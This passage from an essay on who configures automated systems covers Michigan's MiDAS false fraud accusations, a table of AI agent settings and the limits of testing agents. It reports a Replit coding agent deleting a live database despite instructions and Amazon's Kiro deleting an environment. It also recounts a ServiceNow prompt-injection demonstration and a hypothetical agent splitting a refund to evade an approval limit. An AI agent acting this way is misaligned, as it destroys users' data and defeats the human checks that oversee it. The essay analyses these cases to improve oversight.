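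Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that a state review of some of them found 93% wrong. Government Technology reports about 20,000 false accusations in cases that no person had handled, which implies about 21,500 such cases if 93% were wrong. The state was still reviewing about 28,000 cases with some human involvement, where the error rate was lower but still significant. The AI Incident Database's *Fast Enterprises* gives more than 34,000 false accusations and an error rate of 85%, which implies about 40,000 cases and probably reflects a later, larger review. Applying the 93% rate to all 53,633 cases would overstate the errors, but most of the fully automated accusations were wrong at either rate.

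The state auditor's figures also need careful interpretation. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) treats the finding that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud decision as an error rate of 92%. People who appeal are more likely to be innocent, so appeals alone would overstate the error rate. But the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations in 2014, so many innocent people could not appeal in time.

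MiDAS is a clearer configuration failure than most of the hospital cases. The agency and its contractors could change the rules and the deadline and could require human approval, and the agency stopped the unsupervised decisions in August 2015. Question 4 hardly applies, since no official saw the decision. The argument that settings are part of oversight is strongest in cases like this one and the Dutch student grants office.

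Adding a reviewer would have helped only partly. The cases with human involvement had a lower error rate, but many were still wrong, and they may have differed from the other cases in other ways. Staff who review the output of a bad rule may accept the rule's logic. The agency also had little financial reason to look for errors, because its penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

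Responsibility is harder to divide between the agency and its contractors. The Detroit Free Press' *Judge* (2021) reports that a federal judge allowed claimants to sue FAST and CSG as well as state officials. That ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the contractors were at fault. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. The settlement does not establish who decided to treat a claimant's failure to respond as fraud.

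The agency continued to depend on FAST, asking it for more than 150 program changes during the pandemic, including updates to fraud management and a queue of cases for staff to review, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). Hospital analysts can often edit a rule themselves, but an agency that has to order each change from a contractor may take longer to correct a bad setting and may find it hard to replace the contractor.

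Like Michigan, Australia sent automated debt notices to benefit recipients. The notices began in 2016, and more than 20% were wrong or greatly overstated the debt, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*.

Other agencies have settled such questions before launch. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a tool for a national school system that analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find those at risk of falling behind. Internal reviewers would not allow wider use until the team had limited who could see the risk scores, arranged help for flagged children and planned how to monitor the tool. It was still in a limited pilot when the paper was written. The paper treats the system as stalled, but a similar delay in Michigan might have spared thousands of people a false accusation.

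### Who configures AI agents

In 2026, AI companies place their own engineers with companies and public bodies to set up agents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have businesses that do this. Large consultancies do similar work. Many customers also let their own staff build agents in a vendor's tools, sometimes without programming.

An engineer from the AI company is both vendor and integrator, which complicates the attribution test. Question 1 separates what the customer or integrator could have changed from what only the vendor could. If such an engineer configures an agent badly, the company is responsible either way, but the repair still depends on the answer. These engineers can report a product flaw directly to the people who can fix it, which hospital analysts often struggle to do. An employee who builds an agent alone in an afternoon may have nobody to check the settings.

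| Setting | What someone has to decide | Closest hospital equivalent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Which files, messages and databases the agent can read | The data connections that feed a model | It reads confidential records, or follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a document |
| Permitted actions | Whether it can only draft, or also send, pay and delete | Orders that a template allows | A mistake takes effect at once |
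| Approval steps | Which actions wait for a person | The alert threshold | Too few, and nobody sees a bad action; too many, and people approve without reading |
| Instructions | What the agent should do and avoid | The logic of a rule | The agent misreads an instruction or fails to follow it |
| Logging | Which actions, inputs and versions the system records | The log of alert firings | Nobody can work out later what happened |

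The approval step has the most influence on what a person reviews. Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval, and 90% of requests are below that amount. Staff then see one refund in ten. They would see more if the limit were $20. An agent might also get around the $50 limit by paying an $80 refund in two parts, which a sepsis alert can't do with its own threshold. The shop therefore also needs a limit on the total that one customer can receive.

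Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. They note that the person who works with a system often did not choose how much it could do alone. Bank staff, for example, had to explain an automated system's loan refusals to customers. Lee and colleagues call this a gap between accountability and authority. Their participants used underwriting, scheduling and decision-support software rather than the newest agents. Because they did not interview the people who configured that software, the paper offers more evidence about the consequences of these choices than about how people make them.

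### Failures traced to an agent's settings

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, wrote that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database. He had told it repeatedly not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company would automatically separate the database used for development from the live one.

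Lemkin's instruction was a weak kind of setting, because the agent still had permission to delete the data. Withholding that permission is more dependable because it makes the action impossible, like a hard block on an extreme dose. Masad's remedy suggests the fault was mostly in the product, since users did not have that separation by default.

Amazon blamed another failure on configuration. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services in December 2025 by deleting and recreating an environment. Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls, not AI, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon sells the agent, so it had a reason to prefer this explanation. Still, it responded by changing an approval step, requiring a second person to review access to live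 systems. Both explanations may be true, because the agent chose the deletion and the permissions allowed it.

In November 2025, researchers at the security company AppOmni showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a record on ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows. An agent that read the record could then recruit a more powerful agent to carry them out, because agents on the platform could find and call one another by default. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. This was a demonstration, not an attack on a real customer, but customers who keep the default without reading the documentation would remain exposed.

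These accounts show that settings can cause or permit serious failures by agents, but not how often this happens. Companies publish few such accounts, and the first two became known only after someone complained or a newspaper reported them.

### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

An alert rule gives the same answer each time it receives the same data, but an agent may not. UT Southwestern's method of comparing stored settings with a specification would still catch a wrong permission or a missing approval step. It would not show what the agent does within those permissions. For that, staff have to run the agent many times. If a harmful action occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent test runs is:

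$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A set of 100 tests has only about a 10% chance of revealing an action that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and staff would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would take that action about ten times a day, even though the 100 tests probably didn't reveal it. The calculation assumes that test requests resemble real ones, which is unlikely if attackers write some of the real requests.

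Question 3 of the attribution test is also harder to answer for agents. An analyst can apply a new threshold to old scores, but an agent's earlier actions change what it sees next, so staff can't tell from the old log what would have happened under another setting. They would need to rerun the whole task in a safe copy of the system, several times for each setting.

Researchers found many broken hospital rules because the same alert had fired at a fairly steady rate for years, so a change stood out. AI agents have no comparable history. Their tasks vary, and their behaviour can change when the vendor updates the model, even if the customer changes no settings. Some counts could still be useful, such as refunds per day or the share of actions that wait for approval. A sudden fall in approval requests might reveal a broken approval step, much as an alert that stopped firing revealed a lost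 connection in a hospital. But this works only if someone has logged those actions from the start.

Hospitals also have incident reporting, though it has gaps, and pharmacists who can audit charts against a known standard of care. Companies have no equivalent routine for checking agents. The AI Incident Database collects cases from across the economy, largely from press reports, so it is likely to include a scandal like MiDAS and miss an agent that sent the wrong message to 200 customers. Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many agents are running, what permissions they have, or how many actions they take.
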